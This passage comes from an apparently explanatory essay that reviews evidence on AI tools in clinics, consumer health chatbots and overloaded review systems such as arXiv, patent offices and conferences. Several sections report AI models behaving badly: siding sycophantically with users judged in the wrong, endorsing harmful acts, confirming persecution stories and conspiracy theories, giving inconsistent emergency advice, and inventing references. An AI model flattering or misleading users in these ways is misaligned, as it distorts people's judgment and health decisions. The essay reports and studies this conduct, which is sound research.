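The raw figures slightly favour the officers without the tool, while the adjusted figure favours those with it, probably because the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the tool cuts failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.8% at another. If 60% of the tool group but only 30% of the comparison group attend the first clinic,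 the overall failure rates are 2.1% with the tool and 1.9% without it, although the tool helped at both. Agweyu and colleagues don't report failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is a guess.

The notes improved in a sample of 2,000 visits, where expert reviewers gave officers with the tool better ratings for their diagnoses, documentation and treatment plans (odds ratios of about 1.7 for each). Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. But the researchers found no reliable improvement in the specific decisions they tracked, including those about antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs, high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were very small. For example, only about 30 patients in each group received a malaria drug.

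The experts also looked at 1,000 red alerts. They rated about 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought only 28.4% of these responses were justified.

Officers did at least something about 77% of the alerts, so the 19.5% does not mean that they ignored four in five. The experts criticised 716 responses, but officers had completely disregarded only 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the criticised responses came from officers who had followed some or all of the advice. The experts seem to have been unhappy with officers who fixed only part of a problem.

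### Why didn't patients do measurably better?

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers planned for enough patients to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. On similar assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take nearly 40,000 patients, about four times as many as the trial had. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

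Failures were rare largely because most primary care patients get better, often regardless of what the clinician does. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or infection. In the earlier rollout, the physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet of the patients in that group who answered a follow-up call eight days later, only 4.3% said they weren't feeling better. Most of those errors evidently hadn't made a difference by then.

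These facts would be enough to explain the trial's result. If the tool prevented 13% of treatment errors, as in the rollout, and failures fell in proportion, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%, a change far too small for this trial to detect.

Officers' reluctance to follow the advice fully may also have reduced the benefit. Officers in the trial got no extra incentives to use the tool, unlike in the rollout, which included coaching and rankings. But the rollout didn't show a clear gain for patients either. With the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers also had answers from fewer than 40% of patients. Coaching may well help, but nobody has shown that it would have made the trial a success.

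The 14-day follow-up may have been too short to reveal some missed diagnoses. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, she would have sent him home. If his cold had then cleared up, his treatment might have been counted as a success in a phone call two weeks later.

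A patient's behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. In the rollout, 7.9% of patients prescribed inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those prescribed only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If so, an officer who correctly refuses antibiotics for a virus may see more dissatisfied patients go to another pharmacy.

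The comparison group was also unusually strong. Penda already audited its officers' work, and an earlier system of automatic reminders had helped raise adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could share what they learned. During the rollout, officers with the tool got better at avoiding red alerts, and the share of their visits that started with one fell from 45% to 35%. Many officers in the comparison group may have used the tool during that period, and any habits they picked up would have made the two groups in the trial more alike.

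Bad advice seems a less likely explanation, given the ratings of the red alerts, but safe and appropriate advice may still be unimportant. Njeri said she found the recommendations seldom wrong and helpful about half the time.

A small benefit therefore remains possible. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. They found no harm they could attribute to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harms.

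### An accurate stethoscope that many surgeries stopped using

A British trial of an AI stethoscope more clearly separates a tool's accuracy from how people use it. The device, which isn't generative AI, records a patient's heartbeat and the heart's electrical signal for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then give a yes or no answer for a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease.

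Earlier tests of such devices had been encouraging. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* describes a study of 2,960 American adults in which an AI stethoscope scored 0.85 for detecting a weakly pumping heart. This means that, given one patient with the condition and one without, the device would rate the first as more likely to have it 85% of the time. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* describes another study, in which an AI stethoscope detected about 92% of cases of significant valve disease and an ordinary one detected about 46%. There were only 13 cases, though, and trained study coordinators operated the AI device instead of the GPs who would use it in practice.

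Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 GP practices to receive the stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. Over 12 months, the practices with the stethoscopes did not diagnose more heart failure than the others (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

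The 96 practices with the device had 701,933 registered patients, and their clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations. After 12 months, 70% of surgeries had stopped using the device or were using it only infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports that the researchers blamed the extra steps and poor integration with medical records. Each clinician had to install an app on their own phone and pair it with the stethoscope. False alarms may also have put some of them off, since two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it.

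Low use was probably at least partly expected. The protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), assumed that at least 60 patients per practice would have a stethoscope examination each year. The practices averaged more than 130 with the new device, but even that was too few to have much effect on a whole practice unless the patients were at high risk. At the average rate in these practices, about 24 of the people examined would have been newly diagnosed with heart failure in a year anyway. More than doubling that would add about 32 diagnoses to a total of 1,342, an increase of roughly 2%.

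The researchers did report that patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients at the other practices. The British Heart Foundation's 2025 announcement led with this result, before the main comparison was published. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley, in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), explains why it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The researchers could link records for only about half the people examined, and the comparison patients had seen a clinician but hadn't necessarily been examined with a stethoscope, which a GP may use because they already suspect a heart problem.

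The main result is another reason to doubt the 2.33 figure. GPs were supposed to use the device on people with symptoms such as breathlessness, who are at higher risk than average. If their risk was, say, five times the average, more than doubling detection among them would have raised total diagnoses by about 12%, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is a 2% increase. So the 2.33 probably exaggerates the device's effect, and low use may not fully explain the main result. The algorithm also looks for only one type of heart failure, while the trial counted every type.

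### How much of this is down to people?

Penda's rollout comes close to the test proposed at the start, which was to keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it. Both groups of officers had GPT-4o checking their notes, but only one group saw the results. The difference in errors after March is good evidence that alerts can improve officers' recorded decisions when managers support their use. It can't show how much the coaching contributed, because Penda coached only officers who had the tool and changed the software at about the same time. A cleaner test of the coaching would have given every officer the finished software and coached half of them.

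Comparing the first version of AI Consult with the second is even less informative. The two studies covered different periods and measured different things, and both the model's instructions and the screens had changed. Several of the improvements were also technical, such as faster responses and better timing. These improvements support the view that results depend on the whole arrangement of people and software, but they don't show that the people matter more.

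Korom and colleagues go further and argue that the most critical bottleneck is "no longer better models". Their study didn't test that, because they never tried a stronger model in the same clinics. Officers might have followed more of a stronger model's good advice because it gave them less bad advice. In the study of the first version, Agweyu and colleagues cite interviews in which officers said they lost confidence when the model suggested something that didn't suit their clinic, such as a drug they couldn't get.

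Of the red alerts, 92% were rated sound, but officers fully followed fewer than 20%, which suggests there was more to gain from getting officers to act on the alerts than from making them more accurate. But those ratings leave out problems the model never flagged. In the rollout, physicians found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick. Coaching officers to respond to alerts can't help in visits without one, but a better model might catch some of those errors.

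## What happens when members of the public act on a model's answers?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home often has nobody to check the answer and, unlike the clinical officer in Nairobi who ignored an alert, no medical training to fall back on. That person is the reviewer, the downstream user and usually the person affected. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, which comes to about 13% of all adults.

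A member of the public who asks a model for advice has to describe the problem, judge the answer and choose what to do. Suppose the woman with poor kidney function from the antibiotic example has a sore knee and asks a chatbot which painkiller to buy. She may not mention her kidneys because she doesn't know they matter. If the reply suggests ibuprofen but tells people with kidney disease to avoid it, she may skim past the warning. Even if she understands the warning, she may take ibuprofen anyway because the pharmacy is closed and she already has some at home.

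Doctors ask questions that help patients describe their problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted. Tests of medical models often skip history-taking and start from a written case that already sets out the relevant facts.

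### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe a medical problem to a model themselves. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might involve. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios, choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered.

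The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios with no person involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
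|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

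The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that roughly 45% of the control group named one. The control group and the chatbot users did not differ reliably in choosing the level of care. Across all four groups, 43% of those choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

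On average, a relevant condition came up 95% of the time when the model saw the whole scenario but only 69% of the time in conversation. Incomplete descriptions explain part of that drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only partial information, though in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully say.

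The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model advised calling Australia's emergency number.

The rest of the loss came after a model had suggested the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right. They would have got about 34% right by picking from the models' suggestions at random, so they were barely able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

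The gap in naming conditions is large, but choosing the right level of care matters more to a patient. Someone with a sudden, terrible headache needs to call an ambulance, even if she has never heard of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The models alone chose the right level of care 56% of the time on average, so a participant who always copied the model would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten. A better model could have helped a lot with this choice, if people had followed it.

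The participants were also paid £2.25 to relay a written story, without the pain or worry of a real illness. A real patient might describe her own symptoms better, or panic and describe them worse. The control group had access to a free and reliable national health website, so chatbots might compare better in countries without one. Still, the trial recorded what people chose after a real conversation. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that much of the other research on checking one's own symptoms with a chatbot relies on what people say they would do.

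Tests without real users would not have revealed the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which people using the models scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also used GPT-4o to simulate patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

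### Have newer models closed the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with human participants and current models, so we don't know whether the gap has narrowed. Greater medical knowledge alone would not close it, since the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given all the facts. Models would have to ask for missing facts and make their main recommendation hard to overlook.

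Several researchers have tested newer systems without human users. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 written cases. According to CARE-Bench, the tool recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case mentioned family or friends who played down the symptoms.

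Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test was an exam in which the tool had to choose one of four letters and could not ask clarifying questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot. They have a point, but it means that the test provides little evidence about real users, whether for or against the tool.

Newer models have not improved on every task. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave each chatbot 112 psychiatric cases. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each recognised all 28 emergencies, but their overall accuracy was 42%, 46% and 43%.

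Chatbots seem to have stopped making some errors. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* describes a 60-year-old who read in a ChatGPT answer that bromide could replace chloride. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake. Illingworth was more worried about what their answers left out, which is harder for a reader to notice than a false statement.

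### When the model agrees too easily

Some questions have no answer that a user could look up, such as whether she owes a friend an apology. A model can still mislead her by siding with her too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder quotes an example in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

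According to the paper's headline figure, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This probably means 49 percentage points, because the figures for the three sets of prompts were 48, 51 and 47. The headline figure is also easy to misread, because two of those three figures leave out replies that took no clear position. One set had 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a former supervisor's signature, and a typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of them. Models endorsed 47% of the acts on which they took a position, so a typical model explicitly endorsed about one in ten of all the harmful acts. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say their findings also hold when they count implicit approval.

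In one experiment, 800 adults discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable model or a more critical one. After eight rounds, those who used the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who used the critical one. They were also half a point, or about 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated their model's replies about 9% better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

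The study measured people's intentions after one conversation and did not check who later apologised. It also had no group without a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the critical model changing people's minds. Still, the preference for agreement helps explain why training on people's ratings encourages flattery.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar patterns in ordinary use. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, ran an automated tool on 1.5 million conversations with the company's model, Claude. The tool rated each for signs that it could give the user false beliefs, replace her moral judgment with the model's, or lead her to hand over decisions that depend on her own values.

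Severe cases were rare. The tool found the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Even a low rate can affect many people. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and one in 2,000 carried a severe risk, that would be 50,000 conversations a day.

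In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages with instructions about when to send them, and users came back for more. A few people reported acting on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, or expressed regret about sending messages it had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". In most cases, the researchers could measure only the potential for harm because they could not see what people did after the chat.

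In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, but the result fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. It means that a user's satisfaction is weak evidence of good advice. The share of risky conversations in this set also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models or the users changed.

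### A chatbot that hands over to a doctor

Patients at busy Chinese hospitals often go straight to a specialist without a referral. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes PreA, a chatbot built to prepare both the patient and the specialist for the visit. PreA interviews the patient on her phone, then writes the specialist a report with her history, suggested tests and up to three possible diagnoses. The chatbot does much of the work of getting a good description from the patient, and the specialist judges the result.

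The team refined PreA with patients, carers, nurses, doctors and community health workers from 11 provinces. They limited the interview to about ten exchanges because patients and staff had little time. PreA's report gave evidence for and against each diagnosis, to discourage doctors from settling on the first one. Specialists read it on the patient's phone, so they could not paste it into their own notes.

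The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or to see the specialist as usual. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those who didn't. Specialists spent about 11 extra seconds reading the report, so they saved about 65 seconds per patient overall. The patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, although many might otherwise have spent that time waiting. Help from staff made no measurable difference.

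Patients who used PreA alone also found it easier to communicate with the doctor (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44). Specialists rated PreA's reports far above the usual ones for coordinating care, as expected given that the comparison report contained only the patient's age and sex. Specialists wrote similar notes whether or not they had seen a PreA report, which suggests that they were not simply adopting its conclusions.

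These results do not show that patients became healthier or that doctors missed nothing in the shorter consultations. PreA's patients had already decided to see a doctor, so they did not face the hardest choice in the Oxford trial. The results are evidence that a chatbot can collect a useful history when someone has designed the next step, but not that people can safely decide on their own whether they need care.

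Tao and colleagues also trained PreA on recordings of 515 ordinary local consultations. In tests with simulated patients, expert ratings of its diagnoses fell from 4.67 to 2.47 out of 5. The retrained model reproduced the habits of hurried doctors, such as leaving out questions that guidelines recommend.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner test of how much the design of the conversation matters, because it compared two chatbots that used the same model. In Google's health app, 802 American adults prepared for a medical appointment with either a plain chatbot or one that followed a set procedure. The second chatbot asked about the patient's situation, helped her list questions for the doctor and wrote a summary. Patients rated the second chatbot higher, and so did clinicians who didn't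 know which chatbot they were judging. But the clinicians' ratings of a conversation did not reliably match the patient's own, so a developer that looked only at patients' ratings could miss problems that a clinician would see.

People seem to like it when a chatbot asks them questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred a chatbot that asked for missing context over the model it was based on. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people felt better understood after clarifying questions and asked for fewer changes to the answer. According to the paper, they may also look less closely for remaining problems.

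### What does "AI can make mistakes" achieve?

The usual safeguard for members of the public is a line at the bottom of the screen saying that the AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with a series of cards that described particular risks, with examples of bad health advice. Of the 500 American adults in the study, 116 saw only the standard line, while the others first read the cards. Everyone then looked at the same five conversations with ChatGPT.

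People who read the cards trusted chatbots for health information less than people who saw only the standard line, averaging 2.73 out of 5 compared with 3.13. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general ones did. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the standard line, a difference that could be due to chance.

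Every group saw some kind of warning, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the standard warning has any effect. The experiment also didn't test whether people became better at spotting wrong answers. Lower trust may only have made them more willing to reject any advice, good or bad.

Telling people that advice comes from a machine may not help much either. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, some participants believed that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. A flattering reply influenced both groups to a similar extent.

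Few people seem to check what a chatbot tells them. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About a fifth of those 63 had cross-checked what they read, and about half had followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines and health websites, so some who didn't check may never have planned to act on the answer.

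*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that companies and official guidance leave checking almost entirely to users but give them almost no way to do it. The evidence on health advice mostly supports this. Participants in the Oxford trial were poor at picking out the right suggestions, and CARE-Bench cites an older national survey in which only 12% of American adults had proficient health literacy. Professional reviewers also miss many errors, but they at least have basic medical knowledge, such as what a normal dose is.

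Warnings are accurate and easy to add, and sometimes only the user can check an answer, as when she asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. The cards that Zhou and colleagues tested also lowered trust most among people who knew least about AI, who tended to start out trusting chatbots more. But a woman who asks about a sore knee can't check for a danger she has never heard of. A chatbot that asked about her kidneys before suggesting a painkiller would protect her better than a reminder that it can make mistakes.

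## What happens when output grows faster than the capacity to review it?

A reviewer who could recognise every error would still need time to read. A model can draft a patent application or a research paper in minutes, but the person who has to judge it reads no faster than before. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the problem as an inequality. Careful review is possible only while

V × L ≤ C

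where V is the number of outputs that arrive in a period, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. A journal that receives 100 manuscripts a month and needs six hours for each must find 600 hours. If its referees have only 400, they can read two-thirds of the manuscripts properly or skim them all.

In both cases the catch rate (d) falls, and the editor may not notice. Suppose 5% of 1,000 manuscripts contain a serious error and referees catch 60% of those, or 30, and miss 20. If submissions double and the catch rate halves, they still catch 30 but miss 70. An editor who counted only the errors that referees reported would see no change.

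### Why hiring buys so little time

Naito assumes that the load, V × L, grows at a compound rate while capacity grows by the same amount each year. In this invented example, a patent office's load grows by 30% a year. The office starts with twice the examiner time it needs and each year adds a tenth of its original capacity. The figures are in thousands of hours:

| Year | Time needed | Time available | Time available with twice the staff and twice the hiring |
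|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 85 | 120 | 240 |
| 4 | 143 | 140 | 280 |
| 6 | 241 | 160 | 320 |
| 8 | 408 | 180 | 360 |

The load overtakes the original office after nearly four years. Doubling everything postpones that by only about three and a half more.

To see why, let g be the yearly growth of the load, a the yearly addition to capacity as a share of the original, and s the starting capacity divided by the starting load. The load catches up when (1 + g)^t = s(1 + at). Taking logarithms gives

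t × ln(1 + g) = ln(s) + ln(1 + at)

The left side rises in a straight line while the right side rises more and more slowly, so the left side eventually overtakes it. Doubling the staff doubles s, which adds only ln(2), or about 0.69, to the right side. If capacity is otherwise flat, this adds ln(2) / ln(1 + g) years, which is 2.6 years at 30% growth. Doubling again adds another 2.6 years but takes twice as many recruits. Slowing the growth gains more time. With flat capacity, cutting it from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time left.

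Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured all three quantities in a real institution to see where review breaks down. It also applies only where anyone can submit, errors can cause serious harm, a person or organisation must answer for them, and no mechanical check exists. The model covers patent offices, courts and scientific journals, but not the clinic with its antibiotic drafts, because the clinic can't have more drafts than patients.

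### Forty thousand papers a month

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, offers a partial test. Its volunteer moderators don't referee papers, but they do decide whether each one is a real contribution to research. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That is growth of about 10% a year for eight years, then about 40% a year for two. The latest month also produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

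The surge varies by field. The blogger paulgp counted new economics papers on arXiv and found that their growth had risen only from 14% to 19% a year. At 19%, doubling review capacity would keep up with the growth for four years. In mathematics, Naito cites a 33.5% rise between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026.

The growth may not last, either. Naito also cites a study of over two million preprints, in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Those are one-time increases, so growth could slow once everyone who wants a model has one, although better models might bring further increases. The result about compound growth applies only while that growth continues.

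In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, which could delay good papers by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026, 404 Media). arXiv had already tried narrower measures, letting moderators limit individual authors at their discretion and, since January, requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one.

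Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, and growth of 40% a year would be about 3% a month, so there is no sign of a slowdown yet. But one month's total can't show what would have happened without the limit, or whether the most prolific authors submitted fewer papers.

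The total might keep growing because the limit applies to the person who submits each paper. Large collaborations can get round it by having different co-authors submit, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, and new people can start submitting. Naito simulates a limit that stops total volume at twice its starting level, but arXiv's rule would do that only if the number of submitters stopped growing too.

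### What reviewers do when they run short of time

The most direct evidence that less time leads to worse review predates generative AI. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), whom Naito cites, studied patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. After promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Experience should have improved their work, so the lost time is a plausible cause, although promotion may also change examiners' incentives.

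It is less clear that AI has made patent applications grow faster than patent offices can review them. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and Naito reports that the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting. A single month is weak evidence of compound growth. Some of these applications may also never reach an examiner, because the office examines an application only after the applicant requests it and pays at least 138,000 yen.

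Academic referees can also save time by letting a model write the review. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, and it classed 15,899 of them (21%) as fully machine-written. Emi's company sells the detector, but it also tested the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and the detector classed none of those as fully machine-written.

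The check shows that the detector rarely flags text that people wrote themselves. It doesn't show how many of the 21% came from referees who had read and judged the paper themselves, then asked a model to write up their notes. Emi thinks that many let the model judge the paper too, because machine-written reviews gave higher scores on average. That is possible, but the scores might also be higher because referees who put in less effort are more generous.

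The figure also doesn't show that overload was the cause. ICLR's own retrospective (2026) reports 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or about four each, though many probably reviewed for other conferences too. For *Beyond Detection*, Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who had helped to run AI and human-computer interaction conferences. All of them described a system under strain long before generative AI. One said that committee members had 8 to 15 reviews each for a single conference and that this tempted people to use AI. Another said that senior reviewers now had to check whether the reviews they oversaw were machine-written. This extra work may offset part of the time that referees save by using AI.

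Invented references are another sign of careless checking. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found that about one in 20 papers accepted at two leading conferences in 2025 had at least two references that a model had probably made up. Referees missed these errors, but that doesn't show they were busier than before, since few referees ever looked up every reference. Such errors are also unusually easy to check by machine, because a program can search for the cited paper.

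arXiv now suspends authors for a year if it finds clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that don't exist, as CERN Courier (2026) describes. Research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

### Limits, fees and queues

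A limit on submissions caps V, but authors can respond by raising L. If a company may file only two patent applications a month, it has a reason to put more claims and pages into each, and a model makes that easy. Naito therefore proposes a score based on features anyone can count, such as claims, pages and references. The office would compare each count with the usual one, multiply the ratios above 1, and charge for a high result. An application with twice the usual claims and four times the usual pages would score 8.

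In Naito's simulations, which rely on assumed ranges, overload typically arrives in year 5 if the only change is hiring more reviewers, and in year 8 if a limit and the score are added. If applicants learn to evade the score within about six years, the full scheme outlasts hiring alone in fewer than half of the runs. Provided that running the limit takes no resources away from review, it never does worse than hiring alone, and it is enough by itself if review time per submission stays constant.

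Patent offices already charge fees for long applications, with mixed results. When the European Patent Office began charging for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, so the fee may have reduced examiners' work by less than it reduced the number of claims. A fee high enough to deter a rich company would be more than a lone inventor could afford.

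Naito considers making applicants wait instead of paying. A person with verified identity would wait at an office for, say, two hours multiplied by the ratio of the application's score to the threshold. This would discourage someone who files thousands of nearly worthless applications but would hardly affect valuable ones. If an application is worth 10,000 to a company that can hire someone to wait for 30 an hour, and its score is twice the threshold, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the company. Waiting is also hardest on people with disabilities and those who live far away. Naito doesn't recommend the scheme, and offers it only as proof that such a requirement is possible.

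The fairness objection applies to plain limits too. Avasthi (2026), a supporter of open preprints, complains that arXiv's limit falls on everyone although a small share of authors cause the problem. A laboratory may have three papers ready after two years of work, or a student may want to post several thesis chapters, while a paper mill can rotate its submitters. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a moderator's doubtful rejection uses up half of an author's allowance for that month. Avasthi also objects that arXiv is setting the pace of science by how much time its volunteers have.

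arXiv could answer that it has already tried leaving limits to moderators, and that picking out the worst offenders uses up the very time it is trying to save. Naito adds that an overloaded institution rations its attention anyway, through delays and skimming, or by trusting famous names. That is a good reason to make the rationing explicit, but not to choose a rule that prolific offenders can easily evade. In courts, where people have a right to be heard, a limit on filings would be much harder to defend.

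Disclosure rules are gentler but save less time, because someone still has to read the paper even when its use of a language model is honestly disclosed. ICLR requires authors and reviewers to say if they have used a language model, and says it will reject papers that hide extensive use. Naito argues that nobody can verify disclosures, citing detectors that wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers. Emi's results suggest that newer detectors wrongly flag human writing far less often.

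Conferences can penalize reviewers who break rules on AI use. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that ICML, another AI conference, rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because 398 reviewers linked to them had broken AI rules they had agreed to. This may deter others from submitting machine-written reviews, but it does little to reduce the number of papers that need review.

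### Can reviewing grow as fast as writing?

Review capacity may not grow in a straight line, as assumed. The 398 reviewers ICML punished were "reciprocal" reviewers, authors who must review in return for having their own papers considered. When a conference recruits this way, its capacity grows with its number of authors. ICLR had nearly as many reviewers as submissions. If capacity grows at a compound rate h, overload comes only if the growth rate of output, g, is greater than h.

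Asking authors to review one another's papers works for conferences because at least some of them are qualified to do it. A patent office can't ask applicants to examine one another's claims. One conference organiser told Chakravorti and colleagues that experienced reviewers were getting harder to find, and that relying on early-stage students could lower the quality of reviews. Author reviewing also fails if each author submits more papers each year without reviewing more.

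Small preprint servers have fewer resources. engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025) describes an influx of AI-generated papers that began around the middle of that year and read well enough to pass a casual glance. The server's moderators became stricter and declined roughly half of all submissions. The server planned to recruit more volunteers and develop tools to help them.

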